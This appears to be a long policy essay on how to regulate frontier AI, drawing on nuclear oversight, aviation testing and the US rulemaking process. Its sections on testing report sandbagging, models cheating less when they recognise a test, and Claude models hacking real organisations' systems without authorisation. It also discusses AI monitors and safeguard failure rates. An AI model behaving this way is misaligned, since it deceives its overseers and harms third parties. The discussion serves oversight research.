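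Joseph Rees, a political scientist, titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the utilities believed that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. He also found that shaming a utility did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board, and senior executives left. Private inspectors had more influence when the company knew that a public regulator could close the plant.

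Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body would also need a regulator behind it. AI companies would have more reason to withhold safety information than INPO's members did, because they compete for the same customers and information about a failed safeguard may reveal how a model works. American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant safely.

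### Fukushima and the captured regulator

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, whose owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a wave of less than six. Three reactors melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall.

The plant had 13 emergency generators. If each of two generators has a 1% chance of failing in an emergency, and the failures are independent, both will fail in only one emergency out of 10,000. But the flood disabled 12 of the 13 at once. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another could also wrongly assume that their failures are independent, if training had left both with the same blind spot.

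A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade". It found that the nuclear industry had captured its regulator. The agency belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power and depended on TEPCO, the plant's operator, for technical knowledge. Officials and the utilities worked together to avoid rules that might have forced reactors to close or strengthened lawsuits against the operators. In 2012 Japan created an independent regulator that could apply new requirements to old plants.

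In 1974, Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. The three strongest federal AI bills would combine the two jobs again for AI by housing the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American business grow. The department's existing AI center, CAISI, already has "innovation" in its name. Commerce has useful staff, and a new agency would take longer to build. If Congress puts the regulator there, it could at least give it a separate budget and its own head with a fixed term.

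### Senator Kelly's hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is the plan that borrows most directly from nuclear regulation. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, published it on 17 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Its hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test the levels against real incidents.

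The Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, one of Kelly's two models, depend mostly on how much radioactive material a building contains. Each material has a threshold quantity. If a building holds 60% of the threshold for one material and 50% for another, the fractions add up to 1.1, which exceeds 1, so the building goes into the higher category. This is quick to check and hard to dispute. AI has no comparable quantity to measure. Training compute comes closest, but it has already become a poor guide to danger.

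Kelly's other model, the biosafety levels for laboratories, suits AI better. The levels depend on how dangerous a germ is, including how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists, and on what the laboratory plans to do with it. Anthropic based its AI safety levels on them in 2023. Deciding which level a model needs can be difficult. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. Users can also make a released model more dangerous by giving it new tools, so regulators would have to reassess its level after release. Biologists seldom need to do this with a known germ, because its properties rarely change much in a year.

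The framework's on-site examiners fit AI well. Kelly would give them full access to facilities and models, and let them check safeguards while a company was still building a model. They would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. Since many of the incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, examiners with access to internal systems could have noticed some of them before outsiders did. The NRC's seven-year limit at one site would be too long for AI, where a few companies employ most of the experts and an examiner may hope to work for one of them next.

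Kelly also cites federal oversight of large banks as a model, but that oversight has a weakness. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Kelly's plan has the same weakness, because it gives examiners no express power to stop a release or order a repair. Its clearest penalties are for defence contractors that hide serious risks, ignore warnings or misrepresent what their systems can do.

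The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Placing ten examiners at each of five AI companies would take only 50. If employing a qualified examiner cost $500,000 a year, the programme would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times CAISI's budget and less than a fifth of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

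## Whether AI models can be tested well enough to certify

Fifty resident examiners could watch every frontier developer in the United States, but an agency that certifies models also needs tests that predict what a model will do in use. Today's tests are fairly good at showing that a model can do something dangerous, but poor at showing that it can't or that it will behave well once millions of people use it.

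### Failures too rare to find by testing

Airliners depend on computers that must almost never fail. A common target for the most critical systems is less than one failure in 10^9 hours. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained why nobody can confirm such a figure by running the software and counting failures. A system that only just met the target would run for an average of

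10^9 hours ÷ 8,760 hours a year ≈ 114,000 years

before it failed once. Testing several copies at the same time shortens the wait, but not by enough. In Butler and Finelli's own example, which is ten times stricter, 10,000 copies would still need 114 years.

Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones get harder to find. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six programs to estimate how long it would take to find just the last bug that had to be fixed, and their shortest estimate was 45,000 years. Having several teams write the same program, so that a majority vote can override one version's mistake, helps less than engineers had hoped. When researchers compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

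Later work on software reliability gives no more reason for optimism. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Aviation gets around this by relying on analysis and careful design as well as tests. Engineers write down what critical flight software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and check every condition in that code. Sometimes they can prove mathematically that a component meets its specification, but Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if the designers planned for it from the start.

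AI has no full counterpart to these methods. A frontier model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody wrote by hand, so there is no line of code forbidding help with nerve gas for an inspector to check. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but not nearly enough to predict everything it will do.

AI models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. To be 95% confident that a model gives dangerous answers at a rate no higher than *p*, testers need about 3/*p* tests in a row without a dangerous answer. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million tests, which would cost $30,000 at a cent each. If the tests were long tasks costing $100 each, the total would be $300 million, and somebody would also have to judge whether each result was acceptable.

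Even then, a model that answered a billion requests a day could give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. But attackers keep looking for a question that works instead of picking at random, and then they share it.

### What a dangerous-capability test measures

Developers mostly test for something narrower than safety, namely whether a model has abilities that could help someone cause a disaster. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes three common methods:

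- Comparison with older models. If a new model does consistently worse on biology tests than one already judged safe enough to release, it probably adds little risk.
- Tests of a bottleneck. If experts think that beginners fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers find out whether the model can supply those skills.
- Simulation of an attack. Beginners attempt a harmless version of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and testers measure how much the model improves their success rate.

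A success in one of these tests is strong evidence that the model has the ability being tested. If Heron breaks into a well-defended practice network, Heron can break into at least some well-defended networks. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may have written poor instructions or given the model too little time. The model may also have refused to try, or it may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

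Whether Heron would break into a network that nobody asked it to attack is a different question. To answer it, testers have to give the model ordinary work in which breaking the rules would be useful, and see what it does. A single bad action is enough to show that the model sometimes misbehaves, but testers can't tell from a thousand good ones what it will do in a situation they didn't think of. The Frontier Model Forum explicitly leaves this kind of testing out of its report.

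### How spending changes the score

A model's score also depends on how much computing power it gets during the test. A model working as an agent uses tokens as it reasons, tries things and corrects its mistakes, and testers usually stop it after a fixed number. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the same models solved steadily more hacking tasks as their token budgets grew, and that about 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. On software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Extra tokens didn't help on healthcare questions, probably because a model can run code to see whether it works but can't check medical advice that way.

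AISI also measured time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the best models on hacking tasks, the horizon was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the first result would think the models couldn't do a task that takes a skilled hacker a day. The smaller budget also made progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

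If a model's score is still rising when testers stop, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. To certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a regulator needs an upper bound. AISI now tries to find the budget at which a model stops improving, and is working on ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from lower-budget ones.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap "harness", software that organises a model's work, then closed the gap. A regulator might therefore certify a model correctly, only for a better harness to make the certificate worthless within a month.

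### From no successes to every run

AISI's hardest hacking test shows how suddenly results can change. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then spent five months on a much tougher network called Zero Energy, which it built with a security company. This time, it did not plant a way in.

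Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the task. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. A model starts on a separate machine without login details and has to take control of the research division's Windows systems. AISI gave three OpenAI models that goal and nothing else. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

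| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

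These results probably overstate the danger to a well-run company in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the results therefore don't describe the models as the public gets them. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models might have done better still with a human hacker's help or a larger budget.

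GPT-5.6 Sol's result is the worrying one for a certifying agency, because a score of zero did not predict that the next generation would succeed every time. A model can also score zero on a small test despite having the ability being tested. If it has a 22% chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all 12 attempts in about one test in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), yet a 22% chance is enough for an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars.

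Competent evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not capable of "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both may be right. But an agency that had relied on Irregular's finding to clear the model for release would have faced AISI's different conclusion in December.

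Thorough testing will be expensive for a small office. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. According to AISI, tasks that take a person a week can require billions of tokens. At that price, 1,000 runs of a billion tokens each would cost $2.3 million, nearly a quarter of CAISI's yearly budget.

### Models that recognise a test

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software could recognise a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

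An AI model may also recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model can learn to spot tests just by becoming more capable, without anybody intending it. Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, which makes the test misleading.

There is some early evidence that models behave better when they know they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took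 a couple of days and used a single task, so the result is tentative. But if the pattern is general, a regulator whose tests are recognisable as tests would see only about a fifth of the cheating.

Developers have better tools than outsiders for studying how models respond to being tested, but they don't always report what matters most. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators who could examine the model's internal states found that in 43% of transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

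A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

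Evaluation awareness thus weakens the evidence from a passed test much more than from a failed one. A regulator can still act on a failed test, but it should be suspicious of a record with no failures.

### What regulators can do with imperfect tests

Supporters of testing can fairly reply that a regulator doesn't have to prove a model is dangerous before it asks for safeguards. In August, OpenAI was testing the model that became GPT-6 Astra against its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An agency could follow the same rule and require more safeguards when tests leave doubt about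 whether a model is dangerous.

The safeguards also need testing. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into helping with forbidden hacking requests, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an 8.5% failure rate is still far higher than aviation expects. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83). OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model stricter with suspicious users, so many attackers wouldn't get 20 attempts.

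Evaluators can also have deeper access than ordinary users. AISI could measure what the Astra models could do because it had versions that didn't refuse. Evaluators could read a model's private reasoning, check its internal states for signs that it has recognised a test, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. An inspector with access to Volkswagen's code could have found the cheating software by reading it. Reading a model's weights is much harder, but the audit of Mythos 5.2 shows that such access can reveal what a model's answers alone would not.

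Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and monitoring an AI model after release can similarly reveal problems that earlier tests missed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitors, which are often AI models themselves, can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions and then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It also warns that many of these methods are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A regulator that approved a model because it would be monitored would have to keep checking that the monitoring worked.

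Finally, a regulator can require a safety margin, as the FAA does for wing strength. A margin in test scores would be unreliable, since Zero Energy went from no successes to a perfect record in one generation. It would be better to test the model with far more tokens than an attacker could probably afford, and to let the approval expire after a few months. Testers can also count how many steps of an attack a model completes, which may show that it is getting close to completing the whole attack.

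### Models still inside the company

If a law requires approval only before release, as the MONITOR Act would, a developer can test a model and use it for research without approval. During this period the company has less to fear from strangers misusing the model than after release, because it knows who its employees are. But the model may have fewer safeguards and much better access to valuable things, including the company's own code and computers.

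Testing a model can itself be risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A regulator that relied on the developer to report incidents would have learned of this one months late, even though the developer was looking for it.

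AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the incident with Mythos 5. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after it had restricted internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Any agency that tests frontier models will need similar precautions before it starts.

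A developer may produce several experimental versions of a model in a week, so a regulator couldn't sensibly spend a month examining each one. It could instead require developers to contain and monitor models from the start, and to test each model formally before giving it wide access to the company's systems. OpenAI already has an evaluation of model behaviour that can block a model before internal use. A law could make such a check compulsory and let outsiders see the results.

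### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the protections that make imperfect tests tolerable. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it. Testers therefore have to judge the model with its safeguards removed and allow for better harnesses that people may write years later.

AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that the decisions will come quickly. According to The Decoder, open models matched the hacking performance that the best closed models had reached about four months earlier, though on The Last Ones they were about seven months behind. If the same lag holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, somebody could publish an equivalent open model between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because the recent jump in ability may be harder to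 copy.

Open models are also cheap to run. A test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. With that many attempts, a weaker model may be more dangerous than its average score suggests.

A regulator could reduce the risk by asking a developer to offer a powerful new model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. Monitoring might then reveal abilities that the tests had missed, while the developer could still switch the model off. Developers of open models would lose some of their appeal to customers during the wait, and the regulator would learn little from the trial about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

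### Which decisions the tests can support

| Decision | Whether current tests can support it |
|---|---|
| Require stronger safeguards because a model has a dangerous ability | Yes, since one well-documented success is enough |
| Delay a release because testers easily got past the safeguards | Yes |
| Approve a model clearly weaker than those already on sale | Usually, by comparing it with them |
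| Declare that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability | Only for a stated budget, set of tools and period |
| Approve the publication of a frontier model's weights | Only if it falls far short of danger without safeguards and with a very large budget |
| Certify that a frontier model will not misbehave | No |

A safety agency could therefore do useful work with the tests it has, but it couldn't offer the same assurance as an aircraft's type certificate. To be honest about this, the agency would list in each approval what the testers tried, how much they spent, which safeguards the developer must keep running and when the approval expires.

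Because the tests are weak, it also matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. If a developer had to prove its model was safe, an agency applying the law strictly could not approve any frontier model today. If the government had to prove the model was dangerous, it could have acted on the Zero Energy results, but it would have had no case against a model whose abilities the testers had missed. The legislature has to choose which of these errors to risk when it writes the statute, because the agency's engineers can't settle that question, however skilled they are.

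## Whether an agency can adapt faster than a legislature

AI test results can go out of date within one generation of models, so any rule that relies on them will need frequent revision. Supporters of an agency say it can revise rules faster than a legislature can. An agency can do some things faster, but issuing a binding federal rule often takes years.

### How an American agency makes a rule

Suppose an American AI regulator wants to stop models from breaking into other companies' systems during hacking tests, as several did in 2026. It decides that developers must cut the test computers off from the internet. It would normally have to go through these steps:

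1. Staff collect evidence, compare options, estimate costs and write a draft with a long explanation. No general law limits how long this takes.
2. If the rule is significant, the agency sends the draft to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which generally has 90 days to review it.
3. The agency publishes the proposal, and anyone can comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. A developer might explain that some useful tests need online software.
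4. The agency answers the significant comments, revises the text and sends it back to OIRA. Then it publishes the final rule. If the rule has a large economic effect, it normally can't take effect for another 60 days, which gives Congress time to look at it.
5. A developer can ask a court to strike the rule down, and to suspend it in the meantime.

White House review, carried out by OIRA, often changes an agency's rules. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a Government Accountability Office study, examined 12 rules that OIRA had reviewed and found changes to ten of them. In five, the binding text changed. Independent commissions such as the SEC were exempt from this review until a presidential order extended it to them in February 2025.

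In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one objection properly. Agencies guard against this by writing longer explanations, which take more time to draft. Congress and the president can also cancel a new rule, and the agency may not then issue a similar one unless a new law allows it. In 2001 they cancelled a rule on repetitive strain injuries that the Labor Department had spent about ten years developing, and the department has never replaced it.

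### How long rules take

GAO also timed 16 rules from four agencies, from the first work on each rule to its final publication. The average was just over four years. The averages for each agency, in years, work out as follows:

| Agency | Before the proposal | From proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
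| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

The slowest, a rule on prescription drug labels, took almost 14 years. GAO warns that 16 rules can't represent the whole government, and its sample contains only rules that agencies finished. But Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a larger study by the campaign group Public Citizen that also found long delays. Rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years from their first appearance on an agency's published agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

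Many American legal scholars believe that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies struggle to issue rules at all. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against every rule the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976 the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. Afterwards it finished 65% within a year and needed two years to reach 90%. But it also issued over 50% more rules a year than before, and it still completed about 88% of its proposals. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious ossification was weak. Their earlier study of all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), reached much the same conclusion.

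Richard Pierce, a law professor, rejected this in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He pointed to the many people with experience of particular agencies who consider ossification a serious problem. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of rules, but Yackee and Yackee's count left out the time before the department published a proposal. In GAO's sample, that was about 60% of the total time. Half of the rules in that sample became final within a year of the proposal, so the two studies' findings differ less than they seem to.

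An AI regulator's rules would probably be among the slower agency rules to finish. At the US Department of the Interior, endangered species rules were among the slowest, because the science was complicated and landowners had a lot to lose. The department finished fewer than 60% of those rules within a year of proposing them.

Sometimes an agency hardly updates its numerical limits. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals. In 1989 it tried to tighten or add nearly 400 limits in one rule, but a court threw the rule out because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply.

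Legislatures can act quickly. California's SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, though the governor had vetoed its predecessor a year earlier. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. But Congress has left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 since 2009 and has passed no frontier AI law in the three and a half years since Altman asked for a licensing agency. An agency's big advantage is its staff, whose job is to keep working on a problem after the public has lost interest.

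Agencies move fastest when they don't make a general rule. They can issue guidance, accept a revised technical standard or decide a single case, as the FAA does with a special condition for one aircraft. An AI regulator could tell Larch next week to disconnect its test computers, if the statute let it set conditions for individual developers. But other developers would have to guess whether the same condition applied to them, so they would have less legal certainty than under a general rule.

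### What the Supreme Court has changed

Four lines of Supreme Court decisions affect how much an AI regulator could do and how safe its rules would be from challenge.

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which matters most for definitions. Suppose a statute requires tests before a developer "deploys" a model, and the regulator decides that this includes giving the model to the company's own engineers. A judge would now decide what "deploys" means without giving the regulator's reading any special weight. Congress can avoid the problem by defining the word or, as the Court accepted, by expressly authorising the regulator to define it within stated limits. Courts still defer to agencies' findings of fact, so a regulator's measurement of a model's hacking ability would be more likely to survive a challenge than its interpretation of a vague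 word.

The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA*, is a bigger threat to regulators that use old laws for new purposes. In November 2021 OSHA ordered large employers to have workers vaccinated against Covid or tested weekly. The Court blocked the order two months later because OSHA's 1970 statute covered dangers at work and did not clearly let it manage a disease that people could catch anywhere. An AI regulator that relied on an old export or emergency law would face similar arguments. A new statute should therefore name the regulator's most drastic powers, even if they seem obvious. The SAFE AI Act does this by authorising limits on how fast models' capabilities grow.

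*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was better news for supporters of an agency. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, schools and people with low incomes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay, with help from a private company. The challengers said that Congress had handed over its power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, because the statute said what the money was for and limited the FCC to raising what was sufficient for that purpose. It accepted the private company's role because the company only advised the FCC, which made the decisions.

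An AI statute could follow the same pattern by listing the dangers, stating the factors the regulator must weigh and leaving the numbers for later. It could also charge developers a levy to pay for testing, and let private evaluators advise an official who makes the final decision. Three justices would have struck down the FCC's scheme, so legislators would be wise to include more guidance than the majority required.

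The last decision rules out a common way of protecting a regulator from politics. Congress used to create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The reasoning is likely to reach most agencies that make rules, decide cases or sue companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a separate case the same day, the Court protected the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's unusual history, but an AI regulator could hardly claim a similar history.

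*Slaughter* changes little for SAFE, since the president could already dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will. It does much more damage to ControlAI's plan for a commission with staggered terms, because the president could probably end any term early even if the terms stayed in the statute.

Congress can still control how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough to need at least one vote from the other party. Both ideas have a serious drawback for AI, because if the president dismissed two members and didn't replace them, a commission that needed four votes might be unable to stop a dangerous model. A better version would require the larger majority only for weakening a safety standard, and let one official issue a short-term emergency order. The statute could also make the regulator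 publish its test results by a fixed date, so that a new head who wanted to hide them would have to break the law.

### Money and staff

CAISI's budget is small, and official sources disagree on its size. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress to their colleagues on the spending committees, gives $10 million a year. NIST (2026), the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, gives $11 million in a budget presentation and asks for $28 million for 2027. The draft Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual civil service scale allows, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives CAISI's current budget as $15 million.

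If a qualified examiner costs $500,000 a year, $11 million would pay for 22 examiners and leave nothing for tests. With $100 million, CAISI could employ 100 examiners and have $50 million left for computing, offices and other staff. A budget of that size would be enough for serious work on five or six developers, though it is about a tenth of what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends.

More money would also help CAISI write rules faster. Yackee and Yackee noticed that Interior Department agencies with shrinking budgets issued fewer rules after the mid-1970s, while those with growing budgets issued more. They offer funding only as a possible explanation, because Congress was also giving the growing agencies more to do.

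The increase has support from both parties. FedScoop (2026) reported in January that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, thought CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte that would establish the centre in statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress would still have to provide the money in its spending bills each year, and a hostile Congress could withhold it without amending the safety law.

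CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months in the job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. A regulator that keeps changing its director will struggle to finish a rule that takes two years.

### When an agency loosens its standards

An agency that can revise a standard quickly can also weaken it quickly. US law requires the Transportation Department to set "maximum feasible" fuel economy standards for new cars. In 2012 the Obama administration planned steep improvements. The Trump administration cut the required improvement to 1.5% a year in 2020, the Biden administration raised it to between 8% and 10% a year in 2022, and in December 2025 the second Trump administration proposed to relax the standards again. These reversals followed changes of administration rather than changes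 in engine technology, and they left carmakers, which plan new models years ahead, without stable rules.

A statute offers some protection, because a president who wants to weaken it needs Congress. But Congress may be willing to help. In July 2025 it removed most of the reason to obey the fuel economy standards by reducing the fine for missing them to zero, though the standards themselves stayed in place.

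Loosening a rule for two years could do more lasting harm in AI than in fuel economy, because a later, stricter regulator could not recall model weights published in the meantime. Legislators therefore have good reason to make loosening harder than tightening. They could put a minimum standard in the statute and let the regulator add to it but not weaken it. They could also require the regulator to publish its evidence and wait six months before a weaker standard took effect, and let stricter standards take effect much sooner.

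State laws are another protection. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Hashim and colleagues note that neither MONITOR nor the FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws. If federal officials relaxed a standard, California could keep its own, but developers might have to follow several sets of rules. The Great American AI Act draft would avoid this by blocking state laws on model development for three years, but if the federal regulator were weak, states couldn't fill the gap.

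The White House already operates the most flexible system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it de facto licensing and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers because the framework is unpublished. Officials can tighten or loosen it in an afternoon, and nobody outside the process could tell which they had done.

### Ways to update a law

Several existing laws and bills combine a stable text with a way to revise it, so legislators have options between a permanent number and an agency with unlimited discretion.

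The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold by a delegated act to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission consults national experts and publishes a draft, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission can also classify a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the act's scientific panel. This is quicker than changing the threshold when one unusually efficient model falls below it. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

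California's legislature kept the power to change its frontier AI law, SB 53. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company could tell, before training a model, that the law would apply. This protects legal certainty well, but legislators can ignore the recommendations.

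New York's RAISE Act creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the state's usual procedure, the office would publish a proposed rule and take comments for at least 60 days. It can fill in details such as what a report must contain, but a rule cannot contradict the statute, so an office can change a number set in the statute only if legislators explicitly allow it.

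Expiry dates put pressure on the legislature to revisit a law. The ban on state laws in the draft Great American AI Act would end after three years, which Trahan's office says would force Congress to "remain engaged". But Congress may simply extend the date. In 2004 it barred the FAA for eight years from regulating passenger safety on private spacecraft, so that the industry could gain experience first. It has extended that ban repeatedly, most recently until 2028. Useful laws can also lapse by accident. A law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks had wide support, but it expired on 30 September 2025 during a fight over government funding, and Congress took six weeks to revive it. An expiry date suits an experimental restriction better than a basic duty such as reporting incidents.

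A planned review is less disruptive because the law stays in force while officials study it. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and evaluate the whole act every four years. Four years is far too long to wait before first reviewing rules on frontier models, but it may be about right for judging how well the regulator works.

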